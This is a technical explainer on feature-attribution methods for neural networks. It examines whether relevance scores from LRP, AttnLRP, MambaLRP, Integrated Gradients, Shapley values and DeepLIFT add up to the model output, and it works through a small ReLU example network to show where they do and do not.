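Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's relevance if necessary. Splitting the bias's share of −2 equally between the two inputs gives (5, −4). Leaving the bias out of the denominator instead divides h1's relevance of 4 in the ratio of 4 to −1 and gives (10/3, −7/3). In this small network, these are also the Integrated Gradients scores. Both pairs sum to 1, so both satisfy the conservation requirement equally well.

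### Skip connections

In a residual network (ResNet), a skip connection carries a block's input around its layers and adds it to their output. The backward pass has to divide the relevance between the two branches. Sending the full relevance down both would double the total at every block, multiplying it by 65,536 over the 16 blocks of ResNet-50.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare two ways of dividing it. Symmetric splitting gives half to each branch. Ratio-based splitting gives the skip connection the share

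|h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

where h_s is the value that arrives through the skip connection and h_m is the value from the block. The block gets the rest, so the shares sum to 1 by construction.

The absolute values keep the terms in the denominator from nearly cancelling, but they discard the signs, as does a rule Bach and colleagues constructed that conserves the total but is unrealistic. Otsuki and colleagues' method loses little more by this, because it already excludes negative scores in the convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers by using the positive-only rule there.

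They checked conservation on 100 ImageNet photographs by adding up the relevance at the network's input and at the inputs of the first and last blocks. All three sums matched the predicted probability of the class. (Propagation starts from the probability, so the scores do not sum to the logit.) The algebra already guarantees this match, so the check mainly confirms that the code is correct. The total balances partly because the rule gives the biases no relevance and passes relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, even though that layer shifts the values.

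Otsuki and colleagues compared heatmaps from four propagation rules that all satisfy conservation. They inserted pixels into a blank image in order of their scores, then deleted them from the original in the same order, recording the predicted probability throughout. Each rule's result was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. On ImageNet, ratio-based splitting reached 0.545 and symmetric splitting 0.517. Both dropped to 0.510 when skip connections that leave their input unchanged received no relevance.

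Their method later breaks the sum by rounding the raw scores to a small number of levels. They round because the raw scores concentrate too heavily on irrelevant regions, and in a separate comparison rounding raised the result from 0.376 to 0.510. The heatmaps behind their best results therefore don't add up to the probability, though the unrounded scores do.

### Conservation up to a factor

Nyiri and Gibaru avoid dividing by a neuron's weighted sum altogether. In a fully connected layer with N neurons, their method, Relative LRP, computes

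R_i = (1/N)·x_i·(sum over k of w_ik·R_k)

where x_i is the value of neuron i and w_ik is its weight in neuron k above. They state that this satisfies conservation up to a multiplicative factor. At (2, 1), the hidden neurons get 9 and −4.5 and the inputs get (13.5, −6.75). These scores are in the same ratio as (6, −3), and they sum to 6.75, which is 2.25 times the output.

The factor depends on the input. At (3, 1), the output is 6 and the scores are (72, −21), which sum to 51, or 8.5 times the output. At (5, 4), the output is 3 and the scores are (56.25, −63), which sum to −6.75, or −2.25 times the output. Any scores with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to add up to a nonzero output, so the property is meaningful only if the factor is fixed in advance, or at least always positive, and in this network it is neither.

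Relative LRP can still rank the pixels of one image, which is how Nyiri and Gibaru use it. But the scores have no common unit across images, and their sum does not measure evidence for the class. In residual networks, the missing factor also puts the two branches on different scales, which produces visible artefacts. Nyiri and Gibaru rescale each branch so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end. This reintroduces division by a sum that can be close to zero, which they acknowledge as an exception.

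Small denominators do less harm in some networks than they seem to. In a bias-free ReLU network under LRP-0, a neuron's relevance is its value times a factor from the layers above. That value equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel. At x = (1, 1.9), for example, the terms of h1 are 2 and −1.9, which sum to 0.1 and give shares of 20 and −19. But the relevance of h1 is only 0.2, so it passes on 4 and −3.8. The division can still cause large scores if a neuron's value differs from the denominator, for example in a sigmoid neuron or when the rule leaves out a large bias.

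### Deep Taylor decomposition

Many rules satisfy conservation, so researchers looked for a principle for choosing among them. The main proposal is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. Samek and colleagues present it as the mathematical framework that LRP fits into.

It builds on the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point r by its value and slopes there:

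f(x) ≈ f(r) + sum over i of (slope of f in direction i at r)·(x_i − r_i)

If r is a root point, meaning that f(r) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. Suitable root points are hard to find for a deep network. A very close one may differ from the input in ways no person would notice, as in adversarial examples. For a bias-free ReLU network, one can shrink the input towards zero, but Samek and colleagues object that the resulting point is usually too far from the input and causes spurious negative scores.

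Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance of a neuron as its value h times a constant c and looks for a point where h reaches zero. Starting from the input x, it moves in some direction v until it gets there. For a neuron with weights w, the resulting share of input i is

w_i·v_i / (sum over j of w_j·v_j)

These shares sum to 1 for any direction v, so they preserve the neuron's relevance. Different directions produce the familiar rules, shown below for h1 at (2, 1), where the value is 3 and c = 1.

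| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Part for x1 | Part for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1), the input itself | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Positive-only | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| w² | (2, −1), the weights | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The w² rule uses the nearest root point. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values. Applied to the whole example, it gives (2.22, 0.78), which again sums to 3.

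The table also shows that the theory restricts the result very little. Every point (p, 2p) is a root point of h1 and divides the 3 into 4 − 2p for x1 and 2p − 1 for x2, so some value of p gives any two numbers that add up to 3, including (103, −100). The original proposal recommends root points that are valid inputs for the layer. If those inputs come from a ReLU, they can't be negative, but this still leaves a range of answers.

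### Objections to the justification

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) use this freedom to make a general argument that considers two cases for a deep ReLU network.

Sixt and Landgraf analyze two cases of deep Taylor decomposition. In the first, the root points stay the same when the input moves slightly. They prove that the scores then equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, plus the relevance at the root point. Going layer by layer therefore gains nothing over the plain gradient, although the method's proponents wanted something more stable. In the second case, the root points move with the input. The chain of derivatives then contains a term for how each root point moves, and the theory does not restrict that term. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable root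 points. They also note that no set of axioms singles out the decomposition, as one does for the Shapley value.

They next object that the expansion is not guaranteed to be accurate. In a ReLU network, it is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They prove that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge that region, and the rules contain no step that keeps the root point inside it.

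Sixt and Landgraf tested how often the rules break this condition, using 1,000 inputs to a randomly initialised network with three layers of ten neurons. A root point in the correct region must have the same gradient as the input. Each of the four rules they tested produced some root points that failed this check, and only 38.7% passed for the gamma rule with γ = 1. Because the network was untrained, the percentages are weak evidence about networks in use, but the failures refute the claim that the rules always find valid root points. Sixt and Landgraf expect more failures in deeper networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

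The assumption that c is constant is also questionable. Under the positive-only rule, h1 in the example receives the whole output, so c is 3/3 = 1 at (2, 1). Halfway to the root point (0.5, 1), the input is (1.25, 1), h1 is 1.5, the output is 0.75 and c has dropped to 0.5. At (1, 1) the output, and with it the relevance of h1, is already zero, although h1 itself is still 1. (Only x1 changes along this line, so x1 gets everything in either calculation.)

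Eberle and colleagues, including Montavon, support the assumption for a version of LRP that explains the similarity of two inputs. They argue that the corresponding factor is approximately constant close to the input. Sixt and Landgraf accept that a local approximation can be correct if the root point stays in the same linear region, so the disagreement is about how far the root points are from the input.

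These objections don't affect conservation, because the shares sum to 1 even if the root point is invalid. But they remove the reason for preferring one conserving rule to another. Sixt and Landgraf quote later advice from Montavon and colleagues to inspect the layers and ask users what kind of explanation they understand best, which leaves the choice of rule to the user.

### Keeping the total while ignoring the last layers

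Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that for certain rules, including the positive-only rule, heatmaps stayed the same after they randomised the parameters of the last layer. If all shares are positive or zero and sum to 1, each layer spreads relevance the way one step of a random walk spreads probability. After many layers, the pattern hardly depends on where the relevance started. Only the total still carries information from the output, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that information too.

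The example shows this on a small scale. Changing the output from 2·h1 − h2 to 5·h1 − h2 raises it from 3 to 12. The positive-only scores change from (3, 0) to (12, 0), which look identical after rescaling. The LRP-0 scores change from (6, −3) to (18, −6), so the negative score goes from half the size of the positive one to a third.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) doubted that the problem was important in ordinary networks. They had tested LRP on a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, and the positive-only rule highlighted the relevant objects particularly well. They suggested that the effect might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

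Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that reached 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but they highlighted different objects when the question changed. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this result to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without reflecting what the final layers do with it. If someone retrained those layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would stay the same.

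Mixing rules helps to some extent. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, and their heatmaps changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the pattern within the convolutional layers remains fixed and that LRP-0 in the layers above only scales it. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, changing the class can brighten or darken each cell of an 8 by 8 grid on the heatmap, but it cannot change the detail inside a cell.

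## Do the scores still add up in transformers?

Transformers are the networks used in current language models. They represent each piece of their input, such as a word or an image patch, as a vector called a token. They process the tokens with attention and LayerNorm, two components that the earlier examples lack.

An attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens. To find the weights, it compares a query, computed from the token it is updating, with a key computed from each token it can include in the average. The softmax function turns the resulting matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a set of numbers from each of them and divides the results by √(ε + Var), where Var is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

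Neither component is homogeneous of degree 1, so Euler's theorem no longer guarantees that gradient times input adds up to the output. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out how each component affects the total.

### LayerNorm removes almost the whole total

When the gradient passes back through LayerNorm, the sum of the gradient times input scores changes as follows:

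sum below = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · sum above

With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001, so a single layer removes 99.999% of the total.

Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm is linear, so it preserves the total, but the division that follows does not. Without ε, doubling all the inputs doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. LayerNorm is then homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores sum to 0 times the output. The small ε only keeps that factor from being exactly 0.

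Suppose we put a LayerNorm without ε in front of the example network. The inputs (2, 1) have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the network receives (1, −1) and returns 6. LayerNorm turns every pair with x1 > x2 into (1, −1), so small changes to the inputs don't change the output. Gradient times input therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, even though the output is 6.

The usual LayerNorm normalises each token's vector separately, so every token's score drops to almost zero just below the layer unless a skip connection carries relevance around it. The scores at the network's inputs can still be large, because attention and biases further down add amounts that do not depend on the total arriving from above. But the sum of the input scores no longer has a fixed relation to the output.

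### Attention adds a covariance

Write p_ij for the weight that an attention head gives token i when it computes output j, so that y_j = sum over i of p_ij·x_i. The tokens affect y_j directly, through x_i, and indirectly, through the weights. Ali and colleagues show that the total changes by a covariance term:

sum below = sum above + 2 · (sum over j of Cov_j(q, x)·∂f/∂y_j)

Here q stands for the matching scores, and Cov_j is the covariance across the tokens, weighted by p_ij. The covariance is positive for an entry of the vectors if tokens that match the query better tend to have larger values in that entry. This is common because the matching scores are computed from the same vectors.

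The factor of 2 arises because a matching score is a product of a query and a key. If all the inputs grow by 1%, the matching scores grow by about 2%, and the average shifts towards the tokens that match best. Ali and colleagues state the formula for inputs and matching scores with a mean of zero, but it holds without this assumption because each of the two extra terms in their general derivation equals the covariance.

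In a small example, an attention head has two tokens, the numbers 2 and 1, and a query of 1. The matching score is the token times the query times ln 3, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 and the output is 1.75. Gradient times input assigns 1.912 and 0.044 to the tokens and 0.206 to the query. These sum to 2.162, which exceeds the output by 0.412, twice the attention-weighted covariance between the matching scores and the tokens.

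### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues restore the total with a change to the backward pass that takes only a few lines of code:

1. Run the model forward as usual.
2. Treat every attention weight, and the factor 1/√(ε + Var) in every LayerNorm, as a fixed number. In software, this means detaching them so that no gradient flows through them.
3. Compute gradient times input for the resulting function.

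An attention head with fixed weights is a linear layer, and so is LayerNorm with a fixed factor. Both now have degree 1 and keep the total, and the scores equal those of the basic LRP rule for linear layers. The method also takes less time than ordinary gradient times input (0.012 seconds per sentence instead of 0.017 in the paper's test) because it computes fewer derivatives.

In the LayerNorm example, fixing the standard deviation at 0.5 turns the network into 6·x1 − 6·x2. The scores are (12, −6), which sum to the output of 6. In the attention example, the tokens get 1.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.75.

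The query gets 0 in that example, although it affects the output. If it were −1 instead of 1, the two weights would swap and the output would be 1.25. Under this rule, queries and keys never receive relevance, because their only effect is on the weights. In ordinary self-attention, a token still receives a score for the content it contributes to the average. But if a head attends to the answer to a question, the relevance passing through that head goes to the answer and not to the words that made the head attend there.

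### What restoring the total did for the rankings

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2 and a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, with each image cut into patches called superpixels. With the attention weights and normalising factors held constant, the sums followed the outputs closely. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases. With plain gradient times input, digit images with higher outputs strongly tended to have lower sums.

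They then tested the ranking of the inputs. They started from an empty graph, or a sentence made only of placeholders, and put back the original patches or words from highest score to lowest, recording the probability of the correct class. A larger area under this activation curve means the method put the most useful inputs first.

| Method | SST-2 | MNIST superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .324 |
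| Gradient times input | .847 | .942 |
| Constant attention weights only | .855 | .942 |
| Constant LayerNorm factor only | .907 | .947 |
| Both constant | .908 | .948 |

The digits had the worse totals, yet their ranking hardly improved when the totals were repaired. A ranking depends only on which scores are larger than others. Adding the same number to every score changes the total and leaves the ranking alone, so a method can rank the inputs well even if its total is badly wrong. (There was little room above .942, but a second test points the same way. When Ali and colleagues removed the least relevant inputs first, the error in the output fell by 26% on SST-2 and only 3% on the digits.)

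The improvement on SST-2 doesn't show that a correct total produces a better ranking, either, because rescaling a sentence's scores by a positive factor can also correct their total without changing the ranking. The LayerNorm rule improved the ranking because it divides the relevance differently, which also corrected the total. Almost all of the gain on SST-2 came from this rule. The attention rule mattered somewhat more for recognising emotions in tweets, where adding it to the LayerNorm rule raised the result from .735 to .750.

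### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) designed *AttnLRP* so that queries and keys receive relevance too. In normalisation, it passes relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as fixing the factor, as Ali and colleagues do. The two methods differ in the attention head, where *AttnLRP* needs two more rules.

The head multiplies attention weights by token values. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance, so this step preserves the total. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split by the symmetry of multiplication and show that the Shapley value with a zero baseline gives the same result.

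The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. For a matching score q_i with weight p_i, the rule is

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · sum over j of R(p_j))

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule as plain gradient times input for the softmax, so the rule does not by itself guarantee that the total stays the same. We can see the effect in the attention example, where the output is 1.75.

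| Method | Token 2 | Token 1 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.912 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 2.162 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.750 |
| AttnLRP | 0.853 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.978 |

AttnLRP assigns 0.875 to the values and 0.875 to the attention weights. Only 0.103 of the weights' 0.875 passes through the softmax, so the scores add up to 56% of the output.

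Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss deliberately. The softmax still returns 1/N for each of N tokens when all the matching scores are 0, so they argue that it has a hidden bias that should absorb some relevance. They count this relevance as preserved, much as Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) states that the AttnLRP rules conserve relevance locally, which is true only if the sum includes the hidden bias.

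Forcing the softmax to keep the total can make LRP numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues found this problem both in some earlier versions that spread the bias's share over the inputs and in some that passed each weight's relevance straight to its matching score. It arises because a matching score can be close to 0 while its weight is not, as can happen with the input and output of a sigmoid neuron.

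They tested faithfulness by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once from least to most relevant and once in reverse, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area means the scores are more faithful. The figures below are from the first version of the paper (February 2024), where the method with constant attention weights is called CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Flan-T5, question answering |
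|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 1.74 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 1.76 |

On Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP did clearly better than CP-LRP, even though CP-LRP keeps the total more strictly. On question answering, the difference of 0.02 is well within the reported uncertainty of 0.14. The large gap for images has another cause, the gamma rule, which AttnLRP used in the linear layers of the vision transformer. CP-LRP reached 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues gave it the same rule.

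### Gates in Mamba models

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads a sequence step by step and stores what it has read in a hidden state. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input and found three places in Mamba where the total of the scores changes. Their analysis also applies to other recent architectures with similar parts.

The first is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, y = x·σ(x). Gradient times input gives a score that exceeds y by x²·σ′(x), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. At x = 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and the score is 2.18. At x = −2, it returns −0.24 but the score is 0.18, which has the wrong sign. Treating σ(x) as a constant when computing the gradient makes the score equal to y at every x.

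The hidden state causes a problem similar to attention. At each step, Mamba computes

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

where h_t is the state and A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input. This dependence lets the model choose what to remember, but it adds a term to the total, as the attention weights do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues again treat the three quantities as constants, so the inputs that decided what the model remembers get no relevance for that decision.

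Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the result by a gate that also depends on the input. Once the other two parts behave linearly, the product has degree 2, and gradient times input doubles the total. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant:

y = 0.5·(a·b) + 0.5·[a·b, held constant]

This halves the gradient, so each factor gets half of the relevance, as in AttnLRP's rule for products. Holding one factor constant would also keep the total unchanged but give all the relevance to the other factor, and it did worse in their experiments.

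With all three changes, the scores summed to nearly the output for a language model and an image model, whereas the sums for plain gradient times input were far off. Biases again accounted for the remaining difference. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.715 in a faithfulness test like the one for AttnLRP. A simpler version of LRP, with a special rule only for the normalisation layers, scored 2.548, and gradient times input scored −0.018, no better than random. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed each change in turn.

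| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU change | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate change | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the hidden-state change | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Each omission breaks conservation, but users can't judge from a wrong total how badly the ranking is damaged. Without the gate change, relevance doubles at every gate, yet the method keeps about 85% of its ImageNet result. Without the hidden-state change, it keeps almost none of that result.

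### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer has no information about the order of its tokens unless its designers supply it. They often do so by adding a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation because they ignore the relevance that belongs to position. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and a position, and divide the relevance of each sum between its two terms in proportion to their size.

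Suppose each input of the example network is a word value plus a position value, with x1 = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and x2 = 2 + (−1) = 1. The network's scores are still (6, −3).

| Input | Score | Part for the word | Part for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

If we leave out the positions' scores, the word scores sum to −1.5 for an output of 3. Whether an earlier method makes this mistake depends on where it stops tracing relevance back. Ali and colleagues checked conservation on the embedding vectors with the positions already added, so their totals include the positions' relevance. However, their scores cannot separate a word's contribution from that of its position in the sentence.

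Many recent language models, including the LLaMA family, use rotary encoding instead. Every attention layer rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. The position then affects only the attention weights, so a method that holds those weights constant assigns it no relevance. Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP, which sends relevance to queries and keys. They assign half the relevance of each rotated query and each rotated key to the rotation, and collect it separately for every layer.

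They prove that their rules for positions satisfy conservation, but the scores they report do not add up to the output, because they sum only the positive entries for each token. In the example, the first token would get 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 and the second would get 3, a total of 9 for an output of 3. They report clear improvements over earlier methods in language and vision tests, and say that the relevance of the positions alone sometimes beats standard methods. Since these scores include only positive relevance, the improvements are evidence for giving positions a share, but little evidence that a correct total matters.

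### Scores for internal components and recent uses

If every layer preserves total relevance, the backward pass can stop early, and the scores for internal components will also sum to the output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped LRP at the attention heads to find which ones mattered. RelP (relevance patching, 2025) uses relevance scores to search for circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also attributes outputs to components, cites RelP.

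Patching replaces a component's value with its value for another input and measures how the output changes. To avoid running the model separately for each component, we can estimate each change by multiplying the difference in the component's value by a coefficient from a single backward pass. Even when scores are conserved, these estimates may not add up to the true change in the output, because conservation holds only at the input where the coefficients were computed. In the example network, the coefficients at (2, 1) are 3 and −3. Moving to (−2, −1) changes the inputs by −4 and −2, so the estimates are −12 and 6, which sum to −6. The output falls from 3 to 0, a change of −3.

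Each new architecture has so far needed its own analysis. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining rules for elementary tensor operations, such as additions and multiplications, instead of whole layers, so that the rules cover any architecture built from those operations. If each operation's rule preserves total relevance, the whole network does too, but a rule can also be chosen that loses some relevance, as with the softmax.

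Some recent applications do not use the total of the scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies gradient times input with AttnLRP's modified backward pass to forecasting models, to find which past variables influence a prediction. It averages the absolute values of the scores over many samples and uses this average in place of the average squared derivative. Conservation of the signed scores does not limit the average of their absolute values.

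*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) states the conservation law for models that process both text and images, but leaves out the bias terms on the grounds that they are constant and carry no information specific to the input. This is a fair description of the fixed bias in a linear layer, although that bias's share of the relevance still varies with the input. It does not fit the hidden bias of the softmax, the part of the function that its slopes at the current input don't account for. In the attention example, this bias absorbs 0.772 of the output of 1.75. If the query is 0 instead of 1, both matching scores are 0, the output is 1.5, and the bias absorbs the weights' entire share of 0.75.

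## What adds up when scores are measured against a baseline?

Biases, attention and LayerNorm all break completeness for gradient times input, because that method uses only the gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, so its scores sum to the output minus the baseline output in all of these networks, without a special rule for any layer.

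### Why Integrated Gradients adds up

Write b for the baseline. IG moves from b to x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each input:

score of x_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i dα, with the derivative taken at b + α·(x − b) and α running from 0 to 1

Economists already used this formula, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among the people who use it.

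Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(b + α·(x − b)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = sum over i of (x_i − b_i)·∂f/∂x_i

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. Integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b).

A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative doesn't exist, but they don't affect the integral if the line meets them only at isolated points. The line can also run along a kink, as it does from (0, 0) to (1, 2) in the example network, where the weighted sum of h1 is 0 the whole way. As with gradient times input, the slope the software uses at 0 then affects how the total is divided among the inputs, but not the total. Scores can fail to add up when the function jumps. A neuron that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of 0 on both sides,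 so IG gives scores of 0 although the output has changed by 1. IG does not work on tree ensembles for a similar reason, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) notes.

In the version of the example where h1 has a bias of −1, the IG scores are (10/3, −7/3). At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the weighted sum of h1, including the bias, is 3α − 1, so h1 is inactive on the first third of the path.

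| Part of the path | Gradient | Added to x1 | Added to x2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third, h1 inactive | (−1, −1) | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Last two thirds, h1 active | (3, −3) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Whole path | average (5/3, −7/3) | 10/3 | −7/3 | 1 |

Gradient times input gives a sum of 3 instead because it applies the final slope to the whole path, including the one third of it where h1 was off.

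### Other paths and the Shapley value

The proof works for any smooth path from b to x, because integrating the output's rate of change along the path always gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that use such paths path methods. The choice of path affects only each input's share of the total. For example, we can go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by changing one input at a time. In the network without biases, the output is 6 at (2, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). Changing x1 first gives it a score of 6 and leaves −3 for x2. Changing x2 first gives it −1 and leaves 4 for x1.

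| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | Scores without biases | Scores with the bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 6, −3 | 10/3, −7/3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 6, −3 | 4, −3 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 4, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Average of the two orders | 5, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Sum in every row | 3 | 1 |

In the network without biases, every path on which neither input decreases gives x1 a score between 4 and 6. If inputs may also decrease along the path, the total can be split between x1 and x2 in any way. For example, we can raise x1 while h1 is active, where the slope is 3, and lower it while h1 is inactive, where the slope is −1. Each unit of this detour adds 4 to the score of x1 and subtracts 4 from the score of x2. A detour of 24.25 units before the straight line gives x1 a score of 103 and x2 a score of −100.

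The average of the two orders is the Shapley value with a single baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With n features, the score of feature i is

sum over all sets S without i of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S and i) − v(S))

The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The changes in each order sum to f(x) − f(b), so their averages over all orders do too.

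For the network without biases, IG gives (6, −3) and the Shapley value gives (5, −2). Both sum to 3, so completeness cannot decide between them. They differ because one of the two orders passes through (0, 1), where h1 is off, while the straight line stays in the region where h1 is on. The choice therefore depends on whether the network's behaviour at (0, 1) should count towards the explanation of its output at (2, 1). (There are also uniqueness theorems for both methods, which rest on further axioms.)

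In practice, users often choose the method that takes less computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000! orders, so users have to sample them. Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. They also suspect that mixtures of input and baseline can look unlike anything in the training data and distort the scores. A half-dimmed photograph on IG's straight line can be unusual too, although it keeps the picture intact. The difference between the methods may be small for some purposes. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, summarised scores over whole datasets and found no significant difference between the two, so they recommend IG, which takes less computation.

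Other researchers have changed the path. Blur IG starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it, and Guided IG moves the features with the smallest derivatives first. Zhuo and Ge (2024) argue in *IG²* that the straight line can pass through long stretches where the output hardly changes but the gradients still add noise to the scores. Their path starts at the input and repeatedly steps towards an example of another class, as measured in the network's second-to-last layer. Its endpoint becomes the baseline. Each image therefore has its own baseline, and the totals for two images can measure differences from very different baseline outputs.

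### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also divides the difference from a baseline output, but it needs only one pass backwards through the network. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, and records how much every neuron changes. The Rescale rule then treats each activation function as a straight line between its two recorded points. Its multiplier is

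m = (change in the neuron's value) / (change in its weighted sum)

These multipliers take the place of derivatives in the chain rule. If the change in the weighted sum is close to 0, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the differences and receive no score.

In the example with the bias, the weighted sum of h1 rises from −1 to 2 and its value rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The multiplier of h2 is 1. Combining them with the weights gives

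x1: 2·(2·(2/3)·2 − 1) = 10/3

x2: 1·(2·(2/3)·(−1) − 1) = −7/3

These are the IG scores. Each multiplier preserves the change across its own neuron, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(b). Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. The example also shows why the equivalence with gradient times input under a zero baseline requires a network without biases. The summary in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) omits this condition.

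With one hidden layer and a linear output layer, the Rescale rule and IG give the same scores. The weighted sums change at a constant rate along the straight line, so the average slope of each activation function equals its multiplier. In deeper networks, the scores can differ. If we pass the output of the biased example through another ReLU, the result is still 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), but it stays at 0 for the first two thirds of the path. IG uses only the last third and gives (2, −1). DeepLIFT compares only the endpoints, where the new ReLU changes nothing, and still gives (10/3, −7/3).

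The Rescale rule lets positive and negative terms cancel inside a neuron before it assigns any scores. RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule, keeps them apart. It adds the positive terms once before and once after the negative ones, and averages the two effects on the neuron. It treats the negative terms in the same way. In h1 without the bias, x1 contributes +4 and x2 contributes −1:

- The positive term raises h1 by 4 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its effect is 3.5.
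- The negative term has no effect if it comes first, because h1 is already at 0, and lowers h1 by 1 if it comes second, so its effect is −0.5.

We multiply by the weight of 2 and add the scores from h2, −2 and −1, to get (5, −2), which is the Shapley value. The match is exact here because h1 has only one term of each sign. In general, RevealCancel orders two groups of terms within each neuron, while the Shapley value orders the features of the whole model.

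Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, IG and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns a total score of 0 or less, even though the answer depended on both. RevealCancel corrected this, but using it in every layer made the scores noisier because it can assign scores to terms that never activated the neuron. The best version used RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers. Both rules satisfy summation-to-delta, so the improvement came entirely from dividing the same total differently.

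### What the baseline decides

The choice of baseline sets the total that the scores add up to. In the network without biases, the IG scores for the output of 3 at (2, 1) are as follows.

| Baseline | Baseline output | Total to divide | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 6, −3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3, −3 |

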